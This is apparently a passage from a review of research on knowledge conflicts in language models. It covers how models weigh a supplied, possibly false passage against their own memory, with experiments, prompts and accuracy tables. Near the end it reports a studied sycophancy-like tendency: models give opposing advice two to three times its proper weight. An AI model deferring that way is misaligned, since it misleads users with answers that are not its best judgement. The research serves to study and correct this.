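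Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) scored between 76% and 79% with the plain prompt. Asking them to think step by step lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and decomposition raised it by 2 to 5. The researchers report no score for the conflict-checking instruction on Claude, so the instruction alone may have worked as well as the five steps.

Decomposition did not clearly beat the plain prompt on shifted times or distracting evidence, where its lead was well within the margin of error. In step 4, the model looks for a single claim that causes the conflict, which suits swapped names. Leaving out step 4 cut the average to 65.1%, and leaving out step 3 cut it to 66.0%. On shifted times and distracting evidence, these incomplete versions averaged about 57%, well below the plain prompt's 68.8%.

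To test whether longer output alone explained the gain, the researchers wrote a sham prompt with five empty steps, such as restating the passage and listing the names in it. Accuracy fell to 40.1%, so extra text alone was not enough. But the two prompts differed in more than their steps, because the sham prompt ended by telling the model to answer from the context, while decomposition ended by asking for the most reliable answer. The plain prompt also told the model to answer from the context and scored 63.0%, so something else must explain the drop from 63.0% to 40.1%. Restating a false claim may have strengthened its influence on the model, or the scoring program may have missed some answers in the longer replies.

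### Where the correct answers came from

Gemini scored 44.7% with no passage and 63.0% with a supposedly false one, so the altered passages must still have contained useful information. The gap is wider on swapped names, where full decomposition got 88.0% right, so the model correctly answered at least 44% of the questions after getting them wrong on its own. It may have worked out many of these answers from the unaltered parts of the passage, a weakness that Xie and colleagues suspected in name-swapping. That skill is useful, but it differs from weighing a coherent false passage against memory.

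A stricter test used 500 questions from *TruthfulQA* and gave Gemini the most common misconception as its only passage. The plain prompt scored 15.0% and decomposition scored 62.0%, a large improvement on falsehoods like the one on the knuckle page. Without a score for the same questions with no passage, it is unclear how many of the remaining errors came from the misconception and how many from gaps in the model's knowledge.

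Gemini wrote the false passages on which it was tested. The Claude models' higher scores with the plain prompt could therefore reflect greater knowledge, or Gemini could have been more likely than they were to accept falsehoods it had written. Text from a language model also tends to be more uniform than human misinformation. A manual check of 200 altered passages found a genuine conflict in 92% of them, so some items did not test how models handle contradictory information.

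The design also cannot show what the model remembered. Step 2 asks for the model's own answer with the passage in view, so the model may take its answer from the passage. Step 3 would then find no conflict, and the remaining steps would have nothing to resolve.

### The cost when the passage is right

With unaltered passages, decomposition lowered Gemini's accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. The reason may be the wording of step 4, which has the model judge the passage against "established" knowledge that it can only get from its own training. Gemini could answer fewer than half of these questions unaided, so it will sometimes have rejected a correct passage because its own answer was wrong.

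Whether decomposition is worth using on every question depends, as with any fixed rule, on how many passages are false. Decomposition beats the plain prompt only when more than 54% are false, and few search tools are that unreliable. If only 10% are false, the plain prompt gets 82.7% of questions right and decomposition gets 68.3%.

One remedy is to use the five steps only when the passage contradicts the model's answer. The researchers had Gemini rate how strongly each altered passage contradicted that answer, and sent the 30% of cases with high ratings through the five steps. Accuracy on the altered passages was 68.5%, compared with the roughly 67.5% expected from choosing 30% of cases at random. The result fits the argument that the strength of a contradiction is a poor guide to which source is right, though the researchers tried only one cut-off. Confidence could also be used to choose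 between the sources.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model may score better without using the reasoning it wrote. To test for this, the researchers inserted "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the reasoning before Gemini gave its answer. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0% with decomposition, but only from 63.7% to 61.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

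Gemini's answer clearly depended on the text in its context, but the inserted sentence contains both a false claim that there is no conflict and a decision to trust the passage. The model may have followed that decision. A cleaner test would change only the claim, for example by replacing the model's own answer in step 2 with a wrong one.

Cutting the reasoning off after step 2 also reduced accuracy, to 32.6%. That is lower than Gemini's score without any passage, so losing three steps of argument is very unlikely to explain the whole drop. The interruption probably disrupted the model's required answer format.

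The inserted sentence barely changed the Claude models' accuracy under decomposition, and accuracy rose slightly for Sonnet and Opus. Decomposition had improved their answers, but apparently not because the answers followed from the written resolution. Being told to look for a conflict may have been enough to improve them. Even when the text influences the answer, it may not explain it faithfully. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that models' explanations for opposite answers were nearly as similar as those for the same answer.

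### Checking a passage and choosing which source wins

The conflict-checking instruction tells the model to look for a problem and to prefer a particular source if it finds one. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tried to separate these two requests using 3,629 questions about news events. They first asked each model every question without a passage, then with true or false passages written by Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts allowed only a final answer, so any effect came from the instruction and not from a written explanation.

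The baseline prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted. The "Verify" prompt told them to check whether the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, and then to answer from it or abstain. On events from before the models' training cut-offs, the Verify prompt made all five models adopt more false answers. The rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. For the other three, it was already about 80% and rose by 6 to 10 points.

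Accuracy with true passages also fell, mainly because models abstained. One question was which caucus the US politicians Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini gave the correct name, the America First Caucus, whichever passage it was given. Under the checking prompt, it abstained when the passage contained the correct name and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when a false passage contained that name.

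A well-written falsehood can be sufficient, relevant and consistent, so these checks provide little evidence about which source is right. Context-Driven Decomposition instead tests whether the passage contradicts established knowledge, which can catch such a falsehood if the model knows the fact.

Lai and Huang then compared the two parts of the instruction on 902 events from after the models' cut-offs. Telling models to give the passage priority, without any check, increased false answers in all five models. Adding the check reduced them again. For o4-mini, the rate went from 82.3% at baseline to 97.3% with passage priority and 95.6% with both. For Llama 4 Maverick, it went from 90.7% to 96.7% and then to 79.2%. Checking seems to help, but the instruction to prioritize the passage can outweigh it. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Without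 a passage, the models could answer at most about a tenth of questions about newer events, so they usually had no correct memory that contradicted the passage.

The opposite rule worked much better on older events. When Lai and Huang warned that the passage might be misleading and told models to prioritize their own knowledge, the models recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers they had lost under the checking prompt. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline. On newer events, they also told o4-mini to answer from its own knowledge first, compare that answer with the passage, and keep its own answer if the two conflicted. This did not reduce false answers (84.1%, against 82.3% at baseline), since such a rule can do little when the model never learned the fact.

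Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers too, and GPT-5.1 agreed with it on 92% of a sample. Automatic grading is a concern in conflict research because the grader's own knowledge can affect its grades. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked a reply wrong for repeating a passage's advice to put motor oil on an aching tooth, although it was supposed to grade the reply against the supplied answer, not medical fact. The risk is probably smaller in FutureBench, where most answers are short names or facts.

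### Models that reason before answering

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) investigates why reasoning before answering helps models even on simple factual questions. Reasoning traces often mention related facts, and one proposed mechanism is that these facts help the model retrieve the answer. In a knowledge conflict, that would favour memory. Consistent with this, *IRB* (2026) reports that reasoning models were more reliable than non-reasoning models when the models knew the correct answer but the search tool returned the wrong material. However, all the reasoning models wrote shorter traces when given documents, so they may reason less when a document could mislead them.

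*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) runs DeepSeek-V3.2 with its thinking mode on and off on questions with several documents. This is a closer comparison than one between different models, which cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. In 38.4% of the cases where thinking produced the better answer, the non-thinking version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. This breakdown leaves out the cases where thinking made the answer worse. The documents also disagreed with one another, not necessarily with the model's memory.

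Results from two OpenAI models in Lai and Huang's experiment suggest that better recall does not fully explain why some models adopt fewer false answers. On the older events, the reasoning model o4-mini answered 62% of questions correctly without a passage, and GPT-4.1 mini, which does not produce a reasoning trace, answered 60%. Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini was much better at following the instruction to give the answer it believed. It adopted 33.9% of the false answers, while GPT-4.1 mini adopted 82.1%. But most of this advantage disappeared when the checking prompt gave the passage priority, with o4-mini adopting 87.0% and GPT-4.1 mini 91.6%.

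## Experiments that ask for confidence before choosing a source

The prompts in the previous section asked models for reasons or told them to check a passage. None of them used how confident the model was in its own answer before reading the passage, although a rational choice between the two sources depends on that confidence. The experiments below measure it, or ask the model to reflect on it, and use it to choose between the parametric answer and the contextual one.

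### What predicts which source wins

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou collected almost 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer in each document by graded amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and giving names a slight, significant or comical change, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

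The six models tested have all been superseded. When only the model's own (parametric) answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When only the document was right, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time.

The further an altered value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. For the three models that reveal token probabilities, Wu and colleagues also measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens when the model answered without the document. When this confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the models followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject.

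Both tendencies are sensible, but the second is weak. Even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would make the model only 45 percentage points less likely to follow the document. A document that puts the Olympic 100-metre record at about one second is almost certainly wrong, whatever the model remembers, but the size of a disagreement alone does not show which source is wrong.

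Wu and colleagues then used token probabilities to choose between the model's answer without the document (parametric) and its answer with the document (contextual). Their simpler rule picks the answer with the higher average token probability. This favours the contextual answer, because models give very high probabilities to most answers they take from a text. The second rule therefore compares each probability's percentile among answers of the same kind. Suppose the contextual answer has a probability of 0.97, which is low for a contextual answer, and the parametric answer has 0.80, which is high for a parametric one. The simpler rule picks the contextual answer and the percentile rule picks the parametric one.

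| GPT-4o's choice of answer | Right | Followed a wrong document | Rejected a right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the answer given with the document | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Higher probability | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| Higher percentile | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

The remaining answers matched neither source. These figures give equal weight to cases where only the document is right and cases where only the model is right, which probably favors the percentile rule. The rule ranks each answer against others from the same source, so it tends to choose the two sources about equally often, however reliable the documents are. A search tool that is right 90% of the time would therefore need a different rule.

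### A score that counts right and wrong documents equally

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, use the term situated faithfulness for a model's ability to answer correctly whether the document is right or wrong. They test every question with one document of each kind and compute

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with right documents + accuracy with wrong documents) ÷ 2

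A perfect system would answer every question correctly when given a right document, but when given a wrong one, it could answer only the questions the model gets right without documents. The upper bound on accuracy is therefore the average of 100% and the model's accuracy without documents. GPT-4o mini answered 59.0% of the questions correctly without documents, so its upper bound is 79.5%. The bound is not quite strict, because an altered document can still contain clues. GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% of ClashEval questions correctly without a document and 25.3% with a false one, under one of the prompts.

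Huang and colleagues used six question sets. For one of them, RedditQA, they collected mistaken posts by Reddit users, while most of the other false documents came from language models. They compared several ways of choosing an answer:

- **Direct use.** The prompt tells the model to use the document and gives three worked examples, in all of which the document is right.
- **Implicit confidence reasoning.** The prompt warns that the document may not be trustworthy and tells the model to use its own judgement and knowledge. The question comes before the document, and the model writes only its answer.
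- **Explicit confidence reasoning.** The model first answers without the document, then from the document alone. A third prompt shows it both answers and asks how it reached its own and how confident it is. It then has to check the document against the facts behind its own answer and decide.
- **Confidence threshold.** The system keeps the parametric answer if its token-probability confidence is above 50%, and otherwise takes the contextual answer.

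The explicit version resembles the stricter form of "separate, compare, decide" for the knuckle page, because the model commits to its own answer before it reads the document. The table shows results averaged over the six question sets.

| Method | GPT-4o mini: right documents | Wrong documents | Score | Llama-3-8B: right documents | Wrong documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 93.3% | 10.1% | 51.7 | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0 |
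| Implicit reasoning | 91.6% | 46.2% | 68.9 | 86.4% | 25.0% | 55.7 |
| Explicit reasoning | 87.1% | 51.9% | 69.5 | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 81.4% | 52.5% | 66.9 | 74.1% | 43.3% | 58.7 |
| No document | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.0 | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4 |
| Upper bound | 100% | 59.0% | 79.5 | 100% | 47.4% | 73.7 |

GPT-4o mini scored 51.7 when it used the documents directly, but would have scored 59.0 if it had never read them. Explicit reasoning raised its score by 17.8 points, and implicit reasoning, with no written explanation, raised it by 17.2. GPT-4o, the larger model, gained up to 24.2 points from confidence reasoning and reached 78.1, compared with 74.3 for the threshold.

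Some of the implicit prompt's gain over direct use comes from putting the question before the document rather than from reasoning about confidence. In a preliminary test with false documents, GPT-4o mini answered 48% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the question came first and 33.3% when the document did. On RedditQA, the figures were 78.8% and 46%. Some of the gain also comes from no longer telling the model to use the document.

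With written reasoning, GPT-4o mini rejected more wrong documents but also more right ones. On these averages, explicit reasoning beats direct use only if fewer than about 87% of the documents are right. Implicit reasoning beats direct use until about 95% are right, so it is the safer choice for a good search tool.

### Setting a threshold

If the documents' errors are unrelated to what the model knows, the adviser calculation shows where to set a threshold on the model's confidence. When the model and a document disagree, the model's answer is more likely to be right exactly when its calibrated confidence is higher than the share of documents that are right. That share is therefore the best threshold if the system has to pick one of the two answers. For example, a model that is 75% sure that cracking knuckles does not cause arthritis should keep its answer when half of such pages are right,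 and follow the page when 90% are.

Half of the documents in this experiment were right, so 50% would have been the best threshold for a calibrated model. These models were not calibrated, and the best threshold varied across question sets. Tuning it on separate questions raised the score from 66.9 to 67.8 for GPT-4o mini and from 58.7 to 60.6 for Llama.

Recalibrating the confidence added little more. For Llama on PopQA, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.239 to 0.059, but AUROC stayed at about 0.80. Recalibration changes the confidence values but hardly changes their order, so a threshold on recalibrated confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones any better than a new threshold on the original confidence would. Across the six sets, Llama's score with recalibrated confidence was 60.8.

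Huang and colleagues also applied the threshold to the contextual answer, so the system followed the document only when that answer had a high probability. GPT-4o mini then scored just 53.2. Its token-probability confidence separated right from wrong parametric answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.87, but for contextual answers the AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.62, which is close to guessing. The probability of an answer read from a document likely reflects how clearly the document states it, and a false document can state its answer clearly.

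Asking GPT-4o mini directly whether the document's answer was true worked much better than judging that answer by token probability, and scored 63.5. Asking the same question about the model's own answer scored 65.0, slightly below the threshold's 66.9.

### Why the weaker model gained less

Llama had less correct knowledge to recover, but that explains only part of the difference. Explicit reasoning closed 64% of the gap between the direct-use score and the upper bound for GPT-4o mini, but only 11% for Llama. On TriviaQA questions with wrong documents, Llama was right 64.6% of the time with the threshold and 34.0% with explicit reasoning.

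Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker reasoning. In their example, the question asks in which city Richard Daley was mayor for 21 years, and a false document names Philadelphia. Llama correctly wrote that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which is 21 years. It then said it had no information about Daley being mayor of any other city, noted how detailed the document was, and answered "Philadelphia".

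The prompt may have encouraged this mistake. In one of its worked examples, the model has no information about a French politician and accepts a document because it is detailed. That is reasonable when the model knows nothing, but Llama applied the same argument to a fact it had just stated. Detail is also weak evidence, since an invented document can be detailed too.

Llama's token-probability confidence was a useful signal of its reliability, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81. The threshold rule used this signal directly. The explicit method required the model to express it in text and then draw the right conclusion, which it often failed to do. Training the model to prefer sound confidence reasoning raised its score to 62.4, above the threshold rule's score.

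For three of the question sets, Huang and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, so even a reply that named both answers could pass.

### Writing down what the model knows

In October 2026, Pham Van and Tran built a more elaborate system around their decision model and tested it on their benchmark, GRACE. The context in GRACE is a list of facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each question comes with four versions of the list. For a question about who wrote *The Double Helix*, the versions would differ as follows.

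| State of the context | Author given in the facts |
|---|---|
| Right | James Watson |
| Missing | None |
| Wrong | Vladimir Lenin |
| Competing | James Watson and Vladimir Lenin |

Any difference between the four results comes from the context, because the question stays the same. The main experiments used 675 questions and two open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The plain prompt told the model that neither the context nor its own knowledge was automatically authoritative. Even so, when the context was wrong on questions Qwen could answer unaided, Qwen answered correctly only 8.2% of the time and incorrectly 72.4% of the time. Llama was right 12.0% of the time and mostly abstained, as in the comparison with AdaCAD. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge was evidently not enough, so Pham Van and Tran had it write down that knowledge before answering.

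The model reads the question and the facts and writes up to eight notes. Each note confirms or contradicts a fact, adds another one, or connects the question to its answer. The system repeats this six times and counts how many runs produce each note, on the theory that a model will state what it knows in every run but repeat a guess in only some. In one case, all six runs correctly named Niko Tinbergen as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, while a false note about Tinbergen's own adviser appeared once. The counts can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, as in another case where all six runs wrongly named John Maynard Smith as Dawkins's adviser.

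The model writes the notes with the facts in its context, so they don't reflect its parametric knowledge alone. Even so, in a sample of 225 questions with a wrong context, the model's notes showed it rejecting the false fact 78.4% of the time and supplying the correct one 37.3% of the time.

### Giving each note a confidence

A small trained network estimates the probability p that a note is true. It uses the text of the note, the number of runs that produced it, and the model's reply when asked separately whether the note is correct. For Qwen, that reply alone predicted poorly whether the note was true, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65. The network's estimates reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 and were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.01 to 0.05.

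The system does not pass p on unchanged. It presents the note with a confidence c, given by

log-odds of c = log-odds of p + log(U ÷ λ)

where U is the value of a true note and λ the cost of a false one. Pham Van and Tran set λ to 1 and U to 2 for notes that bear directly on the answer, so the system presents such a note at 67% when its chance of being true is 50%. For a true but peripheral note, U is 0.25 and the same chance becomes 20%. The confidence that the model reads is thus deliberately uncalibrated, because overlooking a useful fact costs more than mentioning a doubtful one.

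An earlier attempt attached confidence to the facts in the context, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points. About 14% of the correct facts received a low confidence, apparently because they were unfamiliar to the model, not because it had a reason to think them false. The model then ignored those facts. This is consistent with the failure of the threshold on contextual answers.

### Keeping both answers and choosing between them

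The model next rereads the question with the unaltered facts and the notes. Each note includes a confidence phrase: "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". The model reports the answer from the context, the answer from its own knowledge and whether they conflict, then gives a conclusion. For *The Double Helix*, it reported that the author was Lenin according to the supplied information, but that the actual author was James Watson.

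Finally, a separate trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. A quarter of the contexts in its training data were right. The user sets π, the share of contexts they expect to be right, and the selector adjusts the odds of every answer taken from the context accordingly. Suppose it gives a contextual answer a probability of 40%. If the user sets π to 50%, the odds triple from 2:3 to 2:1, and the probability rises to 67%. The system answers only when its best candidate is above 50%, so it now answers instead of abstaining.

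When the context was wrong, the complete system raised accuracy on questions the models could answer unaided from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. When the context lacked the answer, accuracy on these questions rose from 66.2% to 79.1% for Qwen and from 68.3% to 74.7% for Llama. Pham Van and Tran describe these as results with notes, but they also report Llama's 32.2% for the complete system, so it includes the effects of the trained components. Qwen's 67.0% presumably does too.

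### What the notes add and what the training adds

The next table shows the results of removing one part at a time. Scores are again right answers minus wrong ones, and "all" covers the four states equally.

| Version | Qwen: all | Right context | Wrong context | Llama: all | Right context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45.3 | 64.3 | 17.9 | 35.0 | 57.6 | −4.1 |
| No notes | 23.6 | 68.6 | −47.6 | 20.6 | 46.7 | −25.8 |
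| All notes worded "I am confident" | 38.3 | 61.5 | 7.7 | 25.7 | 55.6 | −32.7 |
| One run of notes, not six | 41.6 | 56.9 | 15.4 | 31.7 | 57.0 | −9.3 |
| No selector | 35.6 | 48.3 | 13.5 | 26.1 | 47.3 | −13.2 |
| Plain prompt | 22.6 | 70.5 | −63.9 | 27.5 | 55.7 | −19.1 |

The best existing method scored 29.4 with Qwen, and no existing method beat the plain prompt's 27.5 with Llama. Removing the notes lowered the score most, by 21.7 points for Qwen and 14.4 for Llama. Without the notes, the extra steps barely improved Qwen's score over the plain prompt and lowered Llama's. The gain therefore can't come merely from calling the model more often.

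But these figures measure how much notes add to a system that has been trained to use them. The version without the selector is closer to elicitation alone, because the model draws its own conclusion from the notes. In that version, Qwen scores 13 points above the plain prompt but Llama scores slightly below it, so writing down its knowledge gave Llama no overall benefit until a trained component chose among the answers. Even this version uses the trained confidence estimates, and Pham Van and Tran report no version of GRACE without both the selector and the estimates. Scores fell when every note was worded confidently, which suggests that the estimates matter, especially to Llama, whose score with wrong contexts dropped from −4.1 to −32.7.

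The trained selector could also lower scores. On Mintaka, a more varied set of 2,432 questions, Qwen's own conclusions from the notes scored 44.2, compared with 11.3 for the plain prompt. An earlier version of the selector reduced the 44.2 to 26.4. It had learned from GRACE that an entity named in a note is often the answer, which is not true of questions that require comparing or counting. On one question about an author who had piloted steamboats, it answered "Mississippi River". Pham Van and Tran later fixed this fault. With Llama, however, even the conclusions from the notes scored below the plain prompt on Mintaka, partly because the model often failed to follow the required format.

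They did not test Huang and colleagues' prompts on GRACE. An explicit warning and a question placed before the context had recovered much of GPT-4o mini's knowledge, and they might have achieved part of the same effect here with far less computation. The complete system makes about 12 model calls per question and takes 5.2 seconds with Qwen, compared with 0.07 seconds for the plain prompt.

The two-part answer is useful even when the final choice is wrong. When the context was wrong, Qwen gave a wrong answer without mentioning a conflict in 11.1% of cases, down from 69.2% with the plain prompt. For Llama, the share fell from 26.4% to 14.1%. But both models also reported a conflict in about one in eight cases when the context was correct. Nobody has tested whether users notice these warnings or act on them.

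### Subtler errors and unfamiliar subjects

Many of GRACE's false facts are as absurd as a claim that Lenin wrote about DNA. In 101 of the 675 wrong contexts, the false answer is "George Washington", regardless of the question. Removing the affected versions of those questions barely changes the overall scores. But Wu and colleagues found that models resist blatant errors more easily than subtle ones, so GRACE may overstate how well the method works.

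Pham Van and Tran then registered their hypotheses and ran the system once on 10,942 question–document pairs from ClashEval. The alterations in ClashEval vary in degree, and 89% of the documents are altered, which makes every total negative.

| Method | Qwen: all | Unaltered documents | Altered documents | Llama: all | Unaltered documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes system (π = 25%) | −22.5 | 83.2 | −36.1 | −29.1 | 44.8 | −38.6 |
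| Plain prompt | −53.9 | 84.6 | −71.7 | −40.2 | 75.3 | −55.0 |
| Astute RAG (starts from memory) | −22.2 | 57.8 | −32.5 | −32.8 | 48.9 | −43.3 |
| GenRead (never reads the document) | −35.9 | −38.5 | −35.5 | −9.5 | −9.1 | −9.5 |

With Qwen, the notes system kept nearly all the value of the unaltered documents and lost much less on the altered ones. It tied with Astute RAG overall, and would have been ahead if at least a quarter of the documents had been unaltered. With Llama, it answered 51% of the questions on altered documents, compared with 80% under the plain prompt, but the share of those answers that were wrong rose from 84% to 88%. Its total was higher only because it abstained more often. GenRead did even better by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of the questions.

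One reason is that the selector was poorly calibrated on ordinary text. On altered documents, its probabilities also did not rank right answers above wrong ones with either model, so requiring a higher probability before answering would not have made the remaining answers reliable.

The method helps little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60.5% of the time without documents. The notes system scored 2.0 and the plain prompt 11.4. Setting π to 99%, so that the system almost always relied on the context, raised its score only to 8.8. This test is a poor measure of Llama, which rarely answered yes or no. On unfamiliar types of question about Wikidata, where both models' own knowledge was poor and the contexts were unaltered, the system and the plain prompt were statistically tied.

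Outdated knowledge is harder to guard against, because the model may have learned it well enough to repeat it in all six runs. With Qwen, the notes system scored 16.1 points below the plain prompt on GRACE questions about who owns or leads an organisation when the context was right. The model sometimes named a former chief executive instead of the current one given in the context.

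## Experiments in which the contradiction comes after the answer

The explicit prompt that Huang and colleagues tested showed the model's own earlier answer next to the document's. Showing an earlier answer can itself change the decision, because the answer becomes part of the model's input. This happens routinely in ordinary chats. If a model answers that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis and the user then pastes in a page with the opposite claim, the model's first answer is still in the conversation when it replies.

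The message that follows the model's first answer may or may not contain evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes messages that merely disagree ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?") from messages that supply new information, such as a reference note. Disagreement from an adviser of known accuracy falls between the two. The adviser gives no reasons, but its accuracy determines how strong the evidence is, so experimenters can calculate how much the model's confidence should change.

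### The adviser experiment

Kumaran and colleagues, whose 2025 preprint later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used the latitude questions that illustrated the Bayesian calculation earlier. Each trial had four steps:

1. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose correctly about 75% of the time.
2. The experimenters recorded the probability the model gave to each option.
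3. They repeated the question in a second prompt, which either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
4. The second prompt also gave the fictitious adviser's accuracy and its answer, which agreed with the model, opposed it or was itself replaced with "xx". The model then gave a final answer.

Two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy, from 50% to 100%, make 36 conditions. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The third step would be impossible with people, because they remember what they said. A language model used in this way has no memory beyond its input, so replacing the answer with "xx" removes it.

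The experiment measured confidence from Gemma's token probabilities, not its stated confidence. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers softened them with a constant fitted to 40,000 other questions. The adjusted confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88, which makes it a reasonable starting point for Bayes' rule.

### Keeping an answer because it is visible

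Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for favouring an option because one has already chosen it.

Part of the difference is chance, because the models' replies were partly random and a second attempt at the same question can come out differently. Without any advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but the reported averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. With opposing advice, the gap was much larger: Gemma changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Showing Gemma its own answer without any advice also left it 21 percentage points more confident than it should have been.

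The table gives results for the four models that could follow the advice. Newer models have since replaced all four. For the conditions with hidden answers, the last two columns show the observed change in confidence divided by the change Bayes' rule prescribes, so the ideal value is 1.

| Model | Changed a hidden answer after opposing advice | Changed a visible answer after opposing advice | Weight given to opposing advice | Weight given to agreeing advice |
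|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measurable | not measurable |

Across all conditions, the reasoning model o1-preview changed 18.1% of its answers when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden, so reasoning before answering did not remove the bias. OpenAI did not release the model's token probabilities, so no weights could be calculated. For GPT-4o, by contrast, seeing its answer almost eliminated changes when there was no advice (0.7%, against 35.2% with the answer hidden), but barely reduced them when an adviser disagreed.

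### Giving too much weight to opposing advice

All three models with measurable confidence responded to agreement roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but they responded to disagreement two to three times as strongly as the rule prescribes. This overreaction is easiest to see in how confident Gemma 3 12B had to be to keep its answer when that answer was hidden. A rational model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

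| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence needed to keep the answer, by Bayes' rule | Confidence at which Gemma kept its answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions does no better than chance, and the prompt labeled 50% as random chance. Gemma still almost always switched answers when its confidence was below 77%, and rarely did when it was above that.

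The ambiguity in the adviser's stated accuracy partly excuses this switching. But a model that read 70% as the final probability that the adviser is right should also lower its confidence from 80% to 70% when the adviser agrees with it. Instead, the models' response to agreement was close to ordinary Bayesian updating, so the misreading could explain the switching only if the models misread the figure when the adviser disagreed but not when it agreed.

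GPT-4o's weight of 2.44 is less reliable than Gemma 3 12B's weight. GPT-4o's confidence was 15 points too low even when both its own answer and the adviser's were hidden. Something about the second prompt, perhaps the invitation to change the answer, must have lowered it. The weight includes that drop, so it probably overstates how much GPT-4o responded to the disagreement itself.

### How one model can be stubborn and oversensitive

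The next table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian value, in percentage points.

| First answer and advice | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, no advice | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| Visible, no advice | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Hidden, adviser agrees | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Visible, adviser agrees | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
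| Hidden, adviser disagrees | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Visible, adviser disagrees | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

For the two Gemma models, the errors almost cancel in the last row. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence by 17 points, to 63%. When the answer is hidden, the model gives the disagreement 2.58 times its proper weight, so confidence falls by 43 points, to 37%, and the model switches its answer. When the answer is visible, the disagreement gets about 2.0 times its proper weight and confidence falls by 34 points, but seeing the answer adds back about 21. Confidence ends at 67%, close to the correct 63%. Two large errors can therefore produce sensible behaviour, though this example applies averages to a single case.

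These experiments also explain why the same model can seem too reluctant to change its answer in one conversation and too quick to change it in another. The model tends to keep an answer it can see, and it overreacts to disagreement. These effects are separate, and the format of the conversation determines how strongly each appears. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model with these two effects and the initial confidence to data from four-option trivia questions. It then closely predicted Gemma's confidence on maths problems, so the pattern isn't limited to questions about latitudes.

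The overreaction resembles sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which training on human ratings can strengthen. But simple sycophancy would also make models give too much weight to agreement, and they did not. Wanting to please the user also seems an unlikely explanation, because in an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, models followed a user's false belief about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. Training could still have produced a general habit of deferring, regardless of who reads the answer.

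### Whether the visible answer has to be the model's own

A visible answer might have an effect simply because the model copies it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases and its own answer in 8.8%, so it was not copying blindly. This test is easy, though, and copying could have a larger effect when the model is unsure. In another check, they invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained, so it does not depend on the model preferring text in the prompt to facts it has to recall.

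The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. The paper concludes that the model sticks to an answer because the answer is its own.

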